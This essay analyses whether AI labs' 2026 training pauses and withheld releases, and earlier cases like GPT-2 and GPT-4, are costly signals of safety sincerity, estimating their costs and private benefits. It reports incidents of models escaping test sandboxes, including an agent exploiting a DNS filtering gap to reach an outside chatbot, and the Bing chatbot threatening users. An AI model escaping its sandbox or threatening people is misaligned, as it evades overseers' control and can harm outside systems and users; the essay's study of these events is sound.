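Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement. Nolan reported a gain of roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, and the shares finished the day up 15.86 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). 정 (2026), in the Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, wrote that the company's market value rose by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion.

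Investors had many reasons besides the delay to buy Anthropic's shares that day, so the $190 billion gain doesn't show that the company profited from delaying a model or that it made no sacrifice. 정 mentions bargain hunting after the price fell below its initial $83 the week before, and a wider rally in AI stocks in which Alphabet rose 7.4 per cent. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. 金融界 published its note within twenty minutes of the opening, when the shares were already up almost 9 per cent. It attributed the rise to rumours of strong November revenue and did not mention the delay.

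The shares had also risen 10.98 per cent on the previous trading day, before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). Seven days of trading were too few to establish what a normal daily movement was. A cost of $1.9 billion would be about 0.15 per cent of the company's value, far too small to detect in a share price that was moving by more than 10 per cent a day.

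Even if we could isolate the effect of the announcement, the rise would be weak evidence of the reaction managers expected, which is what matters. It does make one cynical account more believable, in which managers guessed that the new shareholders would forgive or even welcome a short delay.

### Whether Anthropic had a choice

Some delays in 2026 were not voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both companies lost time, but the losses are not evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would also have complied.

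November's delay looks different. As far as anyone has reported, no order required it, and Amodei wrote that it did not follow a safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred. That denial is strong and specific, and it would be embarrassing if false.

Anthropic had reviewed its cybersecurity tests over the summer and disclosed three cases in which its models escaped a test environment and reached real outside systems. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspending inessential training. An assessor should count these transfers separately from the November staff moves, because the summer transfers were repairs after a failure. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe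 AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, as Nolan reported.

Anthropic could have ignored the protesters and trained its model on time, so the delay still counts as its own choice. But the pressure gave the company more to gain from looking careful, and that gain should be set against the cost of the delay. Some caution is still sensible, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, repeats his warning that circumstances sometimes force the company to act as it does.

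On these figures, Anthropic probably accepted a loss of up to six weeks' progress and perhaps one or two billion dollars. That is modest for a company of its size, but it counts against the idea that Anthropic cares nothing for safety, provided the benefits it expected were worth less than the loss.

### OpenAI's pauses after accidents

OpenAI stopped training twice in the months before Anthropic's announcement. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a lab tests a model. Another pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second in three months.

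北京商报 describes the incident that set off the September pause. An AI agent working on an information-retrieval task in a training sandbox tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later.

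OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers carried on as usual. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the one in which the escape happened. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the company later said the pause had hurt it competitively.

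That description may be accurate, but much of the cost was unavoidable. A company interested only in profit would also stop a system that had just broken out, because a worse escape could bring lawsuits or a government shutdown. The eleven-day stop should therefore be compared with a short stop to close the gap, not with eleven days of normal training. If closing the gap took three days, only the other eight were a sacrifice. The estimated cost of the abandoned run should also be reduced, since a model that kept evading its restrictions might have been hard to sell.

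A pause after an accident is close to the least we should expect from a company, so it is only weak evidence of sincerity. Carrying on would be much stronger evidence against it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 95 of 100 sincere companies would stop after an escape of this kind, and so would 85 of 100 profit-seeking ones. If we began 50 per cent confident that a company was sincere, learning that it had stopped would raise our confidence to only 53 per cent, while learning that it had carried on would lower it to 25 per cent.

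A proactive delay such as Anthropic's is better evidence about motives in one respect, because fewer profit-seeking companies would choose one without an accident to prompt it. But OpenAI's September pause halted several kinds of work on its newest models, whereas Anthropic postponed one starting date and let research continue. Eleven days of OpenAI's pause might cost a lab more than six weeks of Anthropic's delay, especially if most progress comes from the research that Anthropic kept going.

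The steps OpenAI took beyond fixing the gap are the most informative part of its response. OpenAI said the September incident was less serious than earlier ones, so it had a plausible excuse to fix the gap and carry on. It also adopted practices that will keep slowing it down. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November the company was running its frontier training without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A profit-seeking lab would want some of these precautions too, if only to avoid a third pause, but it would have less reason to keep them once they slowed its training more than another accident was likely to.

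## Private benefits that can turn a sacrifice into an investment

The pauses and delays of 2026 slowed OpenAI and Anthropic and probably cost them money, but they are evidence of sincerity only if each company lost more than it expected to gain. This private benefit is harder to estimate than the loss. It can come from customers, staff, lawmakers, journalists or courts, and much of it arrives years later.

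Anthropic openly wants caution to be profitable. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Firms compete on things that win business, so if the strategy works, profit-seeking labs will copy the restraint, and outsiders will learn nothing about a lab's motives from seeing it. The strategy could therefore make the whole industry safer and Anthropic's own sincerity harder to judge.

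### Doing good without losing money

Economists have studied this problem in other industries. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), David Baron distinguished three reasons a firm might act responsibly: it expects to profit, its managers care about the cause, or activists are threatening to turn the public against it. The conduct can look the same in all three cases. Baron also pointed out that responsible conduct changes a firm's position against its competitors, so a policy can raise a firm's costs and still be profitable.

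A firm can profit from doing good without deceiving anyone. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), Bénabou and Tirole described one firm that does good because it takes a longer view than its competitors and avoids quick gains that would hurt it later, and another that does good on behalf of customers, staff or investors who are willing to pay for it. Either firm can make as much money as a cynical one. A firm gives up profit only when its managers spend the shareholders' money on a cause they favour.

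Suppose 1,000 researchers would each accept $100,000 a year less to work at a careful lab. The lab could then spend $100 million a year on caution at no net cost. The researchers would be making the sacrifice, so we would learn about their motives but very little about the company's.

### Customers who pay for trust

Anthropic has more to gain than most labs from a reputation for care, because about 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses, according to PitchBook (2026). Amodei has described "synergies" between safety work and building models that businesses want. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, gives the example of Salesforce, a business software company whose customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than competing models.

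The market figures are at least consistent with a premium for trust. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google about 20 per cent. OpenAI disputed those numbers. Ramp, which handles payments for American businesses, has no reported stake in Anthropic. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI.

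But a careful company can sell well for other reasons. Kahn thought Claude was winning customers largely because it did their work better, especially coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it for its handling of spreadsheets and presentations. Kharazian found that engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the money therefore comes from a few heavy users who write a lot of software and have good reason to put performance first.

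These customers also aren't very loyal. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports, again from Ramp's data, that businesses switch easily between models according to performance, price and limits on how they can use their data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's difficult third quarter in 2026 mainly to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. A large premium for trust should have protected Anthropic better.

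The kind of safety a customer is buying also matters. A bank benefits directly if outsiders can't trick Claude into revealing its records. It gets no such direct benefit when Anthropic delays pretraining to lower the risk of a catastrophe, although it may take the delay as a sign of a careful supplier. Customer trust is therefore a strong private benefit of work on security and reliability, but probably a much weaker one of precautions against disasters that would hurt everybody.

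We can at least work out how much the effect on business revenue would have to be for a delay to pay for itself. If businesses provide 80 per cent of Anthropic's $81 billion in annualised revenue, a 1 per cent increase in what they spend is worth about $650 million a year. A delay that cost $1.9 billion, towards the upper end of the estimates for November, would pay for itself if it raised business revenue by 3 per cent for one year or by 1 per cent for three. That is a lot to expect from one announcement, given how readily these customers switch, but it isn't absurd. A delay that cost $300 million would need an increase of less than 0.5 per cent for one year.

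### Recruits, retention and morale

The figures on staff favour Anthropic more clearly. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of 650 million professionals, found that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years. The comparable figures were 78 per cent for DeepMind and 67 per cent for OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

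Fortune (2026) reported data from a company called Zeki showing that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for every one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year had gone to Anthropic.

The ratio of 22 exaggerates Anthropic's appeal, because fast growth raises it even if staff are no more loyal. Suppose two labs with 1,000 staff each lose 100 people in a year. If one doubles in size, it hires 1,100 people, and its ratio of hires to departures is 11. If the other grows by a fifth, it hires 300, and its ratio is 3. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to more than 5,000 in November 2026, so SignalFire's retention rates are the better guide, and Anthropic's was barely higher than DeepMind's.

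Retention can still be worth a lot. For every 1,000 people hired, a lab that retains 80 per cent keeps 130 more than one that retains 67 per cent. If replacing each of them cost $1 million, a made-up but plausible figure for scarce researchers, the higher retention would save $130 million. That could pay for a good deal of safety research, though not for a long delay to a frontier model.

Money explains part of the loyalty too. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in late 2025 to more than $1 trillion a year later, which gave employees with shares a strong financial reason to stay. But when Meta offered enormous pay to researchers at rival labs in 2025, Amodei declined to match the offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he said employees were staying anyway. Some of them evidently valued something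 besides their salaries, which could have been the mission, their colleagues or the prospects of the shares.

Anthropic tries to find out which motive an applicant has. According to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. An applicant gives up nothing by answering, so one who wants the job will claim not to mind. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

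Morale is the hardest of these benefits to measure, but Amodei has mentioned it. At the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he said that holding back the first version of Claude "set the culture of the company" (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Staff who have watched a young firm lose money on principle may be easier to lead for years afterwards. If the founders expected this benefit, it belongs in B.

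The benefit from staff can also shrink or reverse. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who believe this won't accept lower pay to work there. A sacrifice might win some of them back, but a lab that has lost their trust will probably have to give up more to get the same response.

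### Rules that weigh more on rivals

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has long accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He says the company plays up the dangers of AI so that the government will impose rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and developers of open models. He made the charge in 2025, after the co-founder Jack Clark compared AI models to mysterious and sometimes frightening creatures. He repeated it in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of wanting a world in which only Anthropic and the government decide who gets powerful AI.

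*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it has supported apply only to cutting-edge models or exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the computing power it requires. He also said he wanted rules that would leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks.

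Such exemptions would answer much of the charge about start-ups. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 5 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 billion, but only 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's. Exempting the smaller company altogether would remove Anthropic's advantage. Kahn agrees that large firms comply more easily, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulation.

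But exemptions for small firms don't help Anthropic's large competitors. Suppose a new law requires every frontier lab to run tests that cost $100 million a year, and Anthropic already spends $80 million a year on such tests. The law would add $20 million a year to Anthropic's costs and $100 million to those of a rival that runs no such tests. If Anthropic's managers expected the law to pass, the company's earlier voluntary spending looks like an investment.

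But a sincere company would support the same law, because it wants its rivals to run the tests. The details a company asks for are therefore more informative. A profit-seeking lab would prefer the law to require exactly what it already does, while a sincere one should sometimes ask for rules that it would find hard to follow. The expected benefit also depends on the chance of success. In 2025 the White House wanted a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and was annoyed that Anthropic had endorsed California's law. Managers who expected rules to help the business had to discount that benefit because the chance of getting it was fairly small, then subtract the harm from having enemies in Washington.

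### Attention drawn by danger

When a lab announces that a model is too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, it also advertises the model to companies that need to find such vulnerabilities in their own software. A lab may also have a more ordinary reason to hold a model back, such as a shortage of computing power, and the warning makes the delay sound better.

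Critics were even more suspicious when Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that the company had confidentially filed for its share offering only days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine. The proposal committed Anthropic to little, since the company would have to slow down only if its competitors did too, and Giansiracusa thought a slowdown had no chance of happening.

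The timing of Anthropic's warnings is weaker evidence. In the first half of 2026 the company released major models, raised money at a valuation near $1 trillion and prepared to go public, so almost any warning would have come close to some financial event. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers or investors the warnings attract.

Warning about AI's dangers can also hurt a company's business. Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and increased opposition to data centres, which Anthropic also needs. Amodei doubts that warnings are the main cause. A company that keeps telling officials its products are dangerous is also likely to lead some of them to act on it. The export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos and its public version, Fable, in June rested on national security concerns.

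### Lower legal exposure

Restraint can save a company from lawsuits. If a precaution lowers the chance of a $10 billion judgment from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves $100 million on average, so any profit-seeking lab would pay $50 million for it.

There is little evidence on how large this benefit is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning from the company's share prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that can't insure itself has more reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for the damage itself.

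A company can't lose more than it owns, so the law gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. If an accident would do $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1.4 trillion, lowering the chance of that accident by one in ten thousand is worth $1 billion to the public but at most $140 million to the shareholders. A company that knowingly pays $500 million for the precaution is giving something up, even after counting the legal benefit. Precautions against enormous disasters are therefore better evidence of sincerity than equally expensive precautions against ordinary lawsuits.

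American companies have to describe their main risks when they sell shares, and shareholders who have been warned find it harder to sue later, so the warnings in the prospectus are not a sacrifice of this kind. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors can therefore defend a costly safety decision more easily than those of an ordinary company.

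### Belief as a licence to compete

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks the most valuable thing Anthropic gets from its concern for safety is its own belief in that concern. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he argues that this belief gives the company licence to favour its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

He understands why cynics regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. He asks why, if Mythos was so dangerous, the company released Fable only two months later and then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. But Fable impressed him, and he could believe that the cautious release was justified. He finds the company's actions understandable and thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies them.

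He describes severe commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, and developers of free models, mostly in China, have trained cheaper imitations on those models' output. If customers come to see all models as interchangeable, most of the profit will go elsewhere, eventually to whoever deals directly with the user. A lab therefore has strong business reasons to limit what competitors can do with its best models.

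A safety-minded lab has another reason to impose the same limits. Thompson had made this point a few days earlier in a newsletter about Fable, which Reece (2026) quotes. Thompson saw "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", while Anthropic's employees and admirers saw a regrettable safety decision that would keep them, as the responsible people, in charge of the technology. Staff who might have objected to cutting off competitors can support a safety decision with a clear conscience. If Thompson is right, a company like this can compete harder than a cynical one because its employees believe they are doing more than competing.

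Unlike the charge of marketing, the argument assumes that the belief is real. So we could become more confident that Anthropic believes what it says without becoming more confident that it would accept a net cost.

Thompson's argument is less convincing as an explanation of everything Anthropic does. A belief strong enough to justify aggressive competition should sometimes hurt the business too. Employees who accept a restriction because they think it makes the world safer may demand a delay for the same reason.

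### When a benefit cancels the signal

Suppose a lab holds back a model for a month to finish its safety tests, at a gross cost of $100 million. Before deciding, its managers estimate what they will gain:

| Expected benefit | Value in $ millions | Does it depend on people believing the lab is sincere? |
|---|---|---|
| New business from customers who trust the lab | 60 | Yes |
| Researchers who join or stay | 35 | Yes |
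| A one-in-five chance of a law that makes rivals wait too, worth $100 million | 20 | No |
| Fewer lawsuits | 15 | No |
| Total | 130 | |

The delay makes a net profit of $30 million. A profit-seeking lab would choose it as readily as a sincere one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the benefits had been only $40 million, the lab would have lost a net $60 million, and the delay would still have been good evidence of sincerity.

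The last column matters because $95 million of the benefit depends on people thinking the lab is sincere. If customers and researchers decided that such delays were insincere, the benefit would fall to $35 million and the delay would have a net cost of $65 million. Profit-seeking labs would then stop delaying, and any lab that still did would deserve to be believed. Benefits of this kind can therefore cancel the signal only while the audience is fairly trusting. But fewer lawsuits and a law that slows down rivals are worth just as much to a lab that nobody believes, so public scepticism can't remove those benefits.

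We can also check whether rivals made the same decision. When a CFR interviewer put to Amodei the cynical view that Anthropic's mission was marketing, he mentioned that Anthropic had been the first lab to adopt a responsible scaling policy and that the other companies followed within a few months. This supports his claim that Anthropic influences the industry. But he was contrasting Anthropic with some of those companies, and if they were willing to publish such policies too, publishing one can't have been much of a sacrifice. Going first was probably somewhat harder, since Anthropic didn't yet know how customers would react.

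Another of his examples is stronger. Anthropic paid a team for about four years to study the inner workings of AI models, and it published the results for competitors to use. He said the work had no commercial value during that time. It may have attracted researchers, which would reduce the net cost, but a firm interested only in sales would have had little reason to keep paying for it that long.

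Rivals that refused a deal may have had less to gain from it. Amodei told Kahn in 2025 that selling to businesses brings Anthropic's incentives on safety closer to its customers', while consumer companies have reason to make their products addictive. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users at the time, and many of them wanted entertainment or company. A stricter chatbot might therefore have been profitable for Anthropic and expensive for OpenAI, even if the two cared equally about safety. The best comparison is with a firm that sells similar products to similar customers.

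Finally, the managers must have been able to foresee the benefit. Suppose a lab turns down a $100 million contract because it thinks the planned use is unsafe. It expects the refusal to bring $20 million in goodwill. A competitor takes the contract, its system causes a serious accident, and alarmed customers bring the first lab $300 million of new business. The refusal earned $220 million more than it cost, but it is still good evidence of sincerity because the managers expected to lose $80 million when they decided.

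That holds as long as the managers thought the accident unlikely. If they gave it a 10 per cent chance, they should have added $30 million to the expected benefit, which still leaves a net cost of $50 million. At a little over 25 per cent, the refusal would have broken even. So if sales rose after a company refused a customer, as people said of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, we need to know how likely the managers thought this was beforehand.

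Managers who expect investors to reward sacrifices for safety have good reason to advertise them. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company was instead playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound like a normal company. This is weak evidence, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously and because the company's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture from the stage on the day the shares began trading. Still, it makes it less likely that Anthropic delayed its next model a month later to please shareholders.

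A benefit can surprise managers only once. If one lab's refusal of a contract unexpectedly brings in customers, the next lab to refuse a similar contract will know about it. Even if Anthropic's managers did not expect the shares to rise when they announced the delay, they may expect it next time, and a second delay would then be weaker evidence than the first.

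## Withheld and staged releases

AI companies have been holding back finished models since 2019, so by 2026 their managers had a good idea of the attention doing so would bring. Outsiders can usually date a delayed release fairly well, but they have more trouble working out what the delay cost the company, because a model that isn't on sale may also be unfinished, too expensive to run or too unreliable for customers.

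### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI said it would withhold the full version at first because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a version with far fewer parameters (the values a model learns in training), then released three larger ones over the next nine months while it looked for signs of misuse.

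| Parameters | Released | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | No score |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions of GPT-2. The scores differed little between the versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which weakened the case for further delaying the release of the largest one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the largest version, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

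By then, people could already get a similar model elsewhere. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, had published their own copy of the largest version, which they made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let several journalists try the model before the announcement, and headlines called it too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work.

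Delaying GPT-2's full release lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers but no revenue, because it had nothing to sell. The publicity was still valuable, since OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in July. GPT-2 probably didn't win that investment by itself, but it may have helped. OpenAI's worry may have been real, but a lab that wanted attention would have had about as much reason to stage the release as a lab worried about spam, so the decision is weak evidence for either motive.

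Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time, and Clark was its policy director. So when Anthropic announced in 2026 that it was withholding Mythos, its leaders already knew how the press treats a model that its makers consider dangerous.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Claude went on sale on 14 March 2023. Anthropic said the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed by then. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had deliberately delayed the release for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was or whether it wanted to start a race.

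Most of this is Anthropic's own account, but some evidence from the time supports it. In April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT appeared, the company published a paper describing a working chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless.

Amodei has called the decision very expensive without giving a figure. The loss looks enormous in hindsight, because ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users and Anthropic never caught up among consumers. But hardly anyone expected that in the summer of 2022. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and Reuters reported in December 2022, after the launch, that the company was telling investors to expect only $200 million in revenue in 2023.

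OpenAI's revenue forecast gives a better idea of what Anthropic's managers could have thought they were giving up. If being first would have brought Anthropic between a quarter and all of the $200 million OpenAI expected, the delay cost it $50 million to $200 million gross. Even $50 million was a serious amount for Anthropic, which had raised roughly $700 million by then. The estimate should include ChatGPT's later value only to the extent that managers saw some chance of such a success.

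Anthropic may also have had less flattering reasons to hold back its chatbot. It was a small research company without a sales force or the means to serve millions of people, and it may not have been ready to launch a product. Caution about chatbots was also common at the time. Google showed its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but then largely kept it to itself, and its managers said a large company had to worry about its reputation if the answers were wrong. A company could therefore hold back a chatbot to protect its profits. But unlike Google, which had a search business to protect, Anthropic had no established product that an embarrassing chatbot could damage.

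The best evidence for Anthropic's sincerity is that it didn't advertise the delay at the time. Holding back a model that most people had never heard of gained it no customers, and it began talking publicly about the delay only when it was ready to sell Claude. It could expect some benefit to morale and recruitment, but probably not enough to cover the cost. CSET cited the delay as a costly signal, which seems right. A likelihood ratio of around 2 in favor of sincerity is reasonable, though it applies to Anthropic in 2022, when the company was small and most of its present employees had not yet joined.

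### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day that Claude went on sale. In between, it worked to make the model safer and more useful. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI published many of the results in a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the company's precautions. It later cited the more than six months it spent on this work as an example of its approach to safety.

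Much of the seven months would have gone on product development anyway, because the training that stops a model giving dangerous answers also helps make it a good assistant. If ordinary development would have taken four of those months, safety work added the other three. OpenAI forecast $200 million in revenue for 2023, so a three-month delay would have cost it at most $50 million, even if every sale depended on GPT-4.

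OpenAI also released ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model, while it was still testing GPT-4. Even if OpenAI meant the public to wait for GPT-4 until the tests were complete, its main partner, Microsoft, put a version of it into the Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the official release. The Bing chatbot soon became notorious for threatening users and declaring its love for a journalist.

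This is why observers disagreed. Anyone who looked only at GPT-4 saw a company that had spent months testing a finished model and then published the model's faults. The CSET paper values the system card but argues that the excitement over ChatGPT drowned it out as a signal. It calls sending more than one signal at a time *multivalent signalling* and warns that the effects can be contradictory. We have to judge the company's conduct in those months as a whole, because a lab could use a slow release of one model to make the hurried release of another look better.

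OpenAI also decided against a longer delay. It had asked forecasters how the release might affect competition between labs, and they predicted that waiting another six months and promoting GPT-4 more quietly would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI published this prediction in the system card and released the model the same month. A sincere company might have made the same choice, since six more months would have been a far bigger sacrifice than the first three and a rival might have released a competing model in the meantime. Together, the tests and the release are very weak evidence about motives. Publishing the forecast was candid, though, because critics could use it against the company.

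### Mythos and its first users

According to Amodei, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. Fortune revealed their existence in March after a data leak. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make that version generally available. It had found that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

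Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out who could use the model. The eleven launch partners were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), four makers of chips and hardware (Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Apple), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a similar model.

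Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

The danger was real. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, that the model had found 271 new weaknesses in the Firefox browser.

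Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that this version, Fable 5, had filters that sent high-risk requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. Vetted partners got Mythos 5. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 per cent less than the April price. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the timing reflected greater confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for its share offering just over a week before the release.

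The delay lasted about four months counting from February, or two counting from the day Anthropic announced a version that outsiders could use.

### How much of its lead Anthropic gave up

Constantin reported that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". We can roughly check this claim against rivals' models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that by late July the Chinese model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the best American models. In August OpenAI said its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In October Anthropic said that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software.

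If Astra was the first real match, Anthropic had a lead of about six months and kept the model off the general market for four of those months. That supports Amodei's description. The comparison is rough because the rivals were catching up at different tasks, and Anthropic's lead may have been several months shorter in general ability than in cybersecurity.

Anthropic could also still use the model itself. Amodei told Chang that Claude helps the company develop new models and products. A lab that withholds a model from customers can keep using it to work faster, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers, so the lead Anthropic lost was mostly in sales.

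To estimate those sales, we assume that Anthropic's annualised revenue averaged $30 billion over the period, given that it more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. We also assume that a general release would have added 5% to 20% to revenue, the same range as for the November delay.

| Assumption or result | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Months of delay | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary revenue in that time | $5 billion | $10 billion |
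| Extra revenue from a general release | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Sales lost with plenty of chips | $250 million | $2 billion |
| Sales lost if the chips could serve only a quarter of the extra demand | About $60 million | $500 million |

The $100 million in free credits added less to Anthropic's costs than it seems to. At June's prices, the same tokens would have sold for $40 million, and supplying them presumably cost Anthropic even less. The credits also gave some of the world's largest software buyers a free trial. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially. This is very likely true, but the loss could be anywhere from tens of millions of dollars to about $2 billion, depending mostly on whether Anthropic had enough chips to sell the model widely.

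### The shortage of chips

Anthropic said it limited the release of Mythos purely for safety, but many people suspected that it simply couldn't handle the demand. Lee (2026) described these doubts in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, noting that the company's service had become known for poor reliability and that outside analysis had cast doubt on how large an advance Mythos was.

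Anthropic really was short of computing power. Amodei told Chang that the company had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in three months, a rate that would mean roughly eightyfold growth over a year. He thought a company with enough demand could always find more chips, though it might take "a month or two". Mythos Preview stayed restricted for about that long after its announcement.

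The price also points to a commercial reason for the delay. A very large model is expensive to run on older chips, and the 60 per cent price cut between April and June suggests either that Mythos had become much cheaper to run or that Anthropic had set the first price high to limit demand. A profit-seeking lab in this position might well have waited for newer chips, and it could have called the wait a safety measure without giving anything up.

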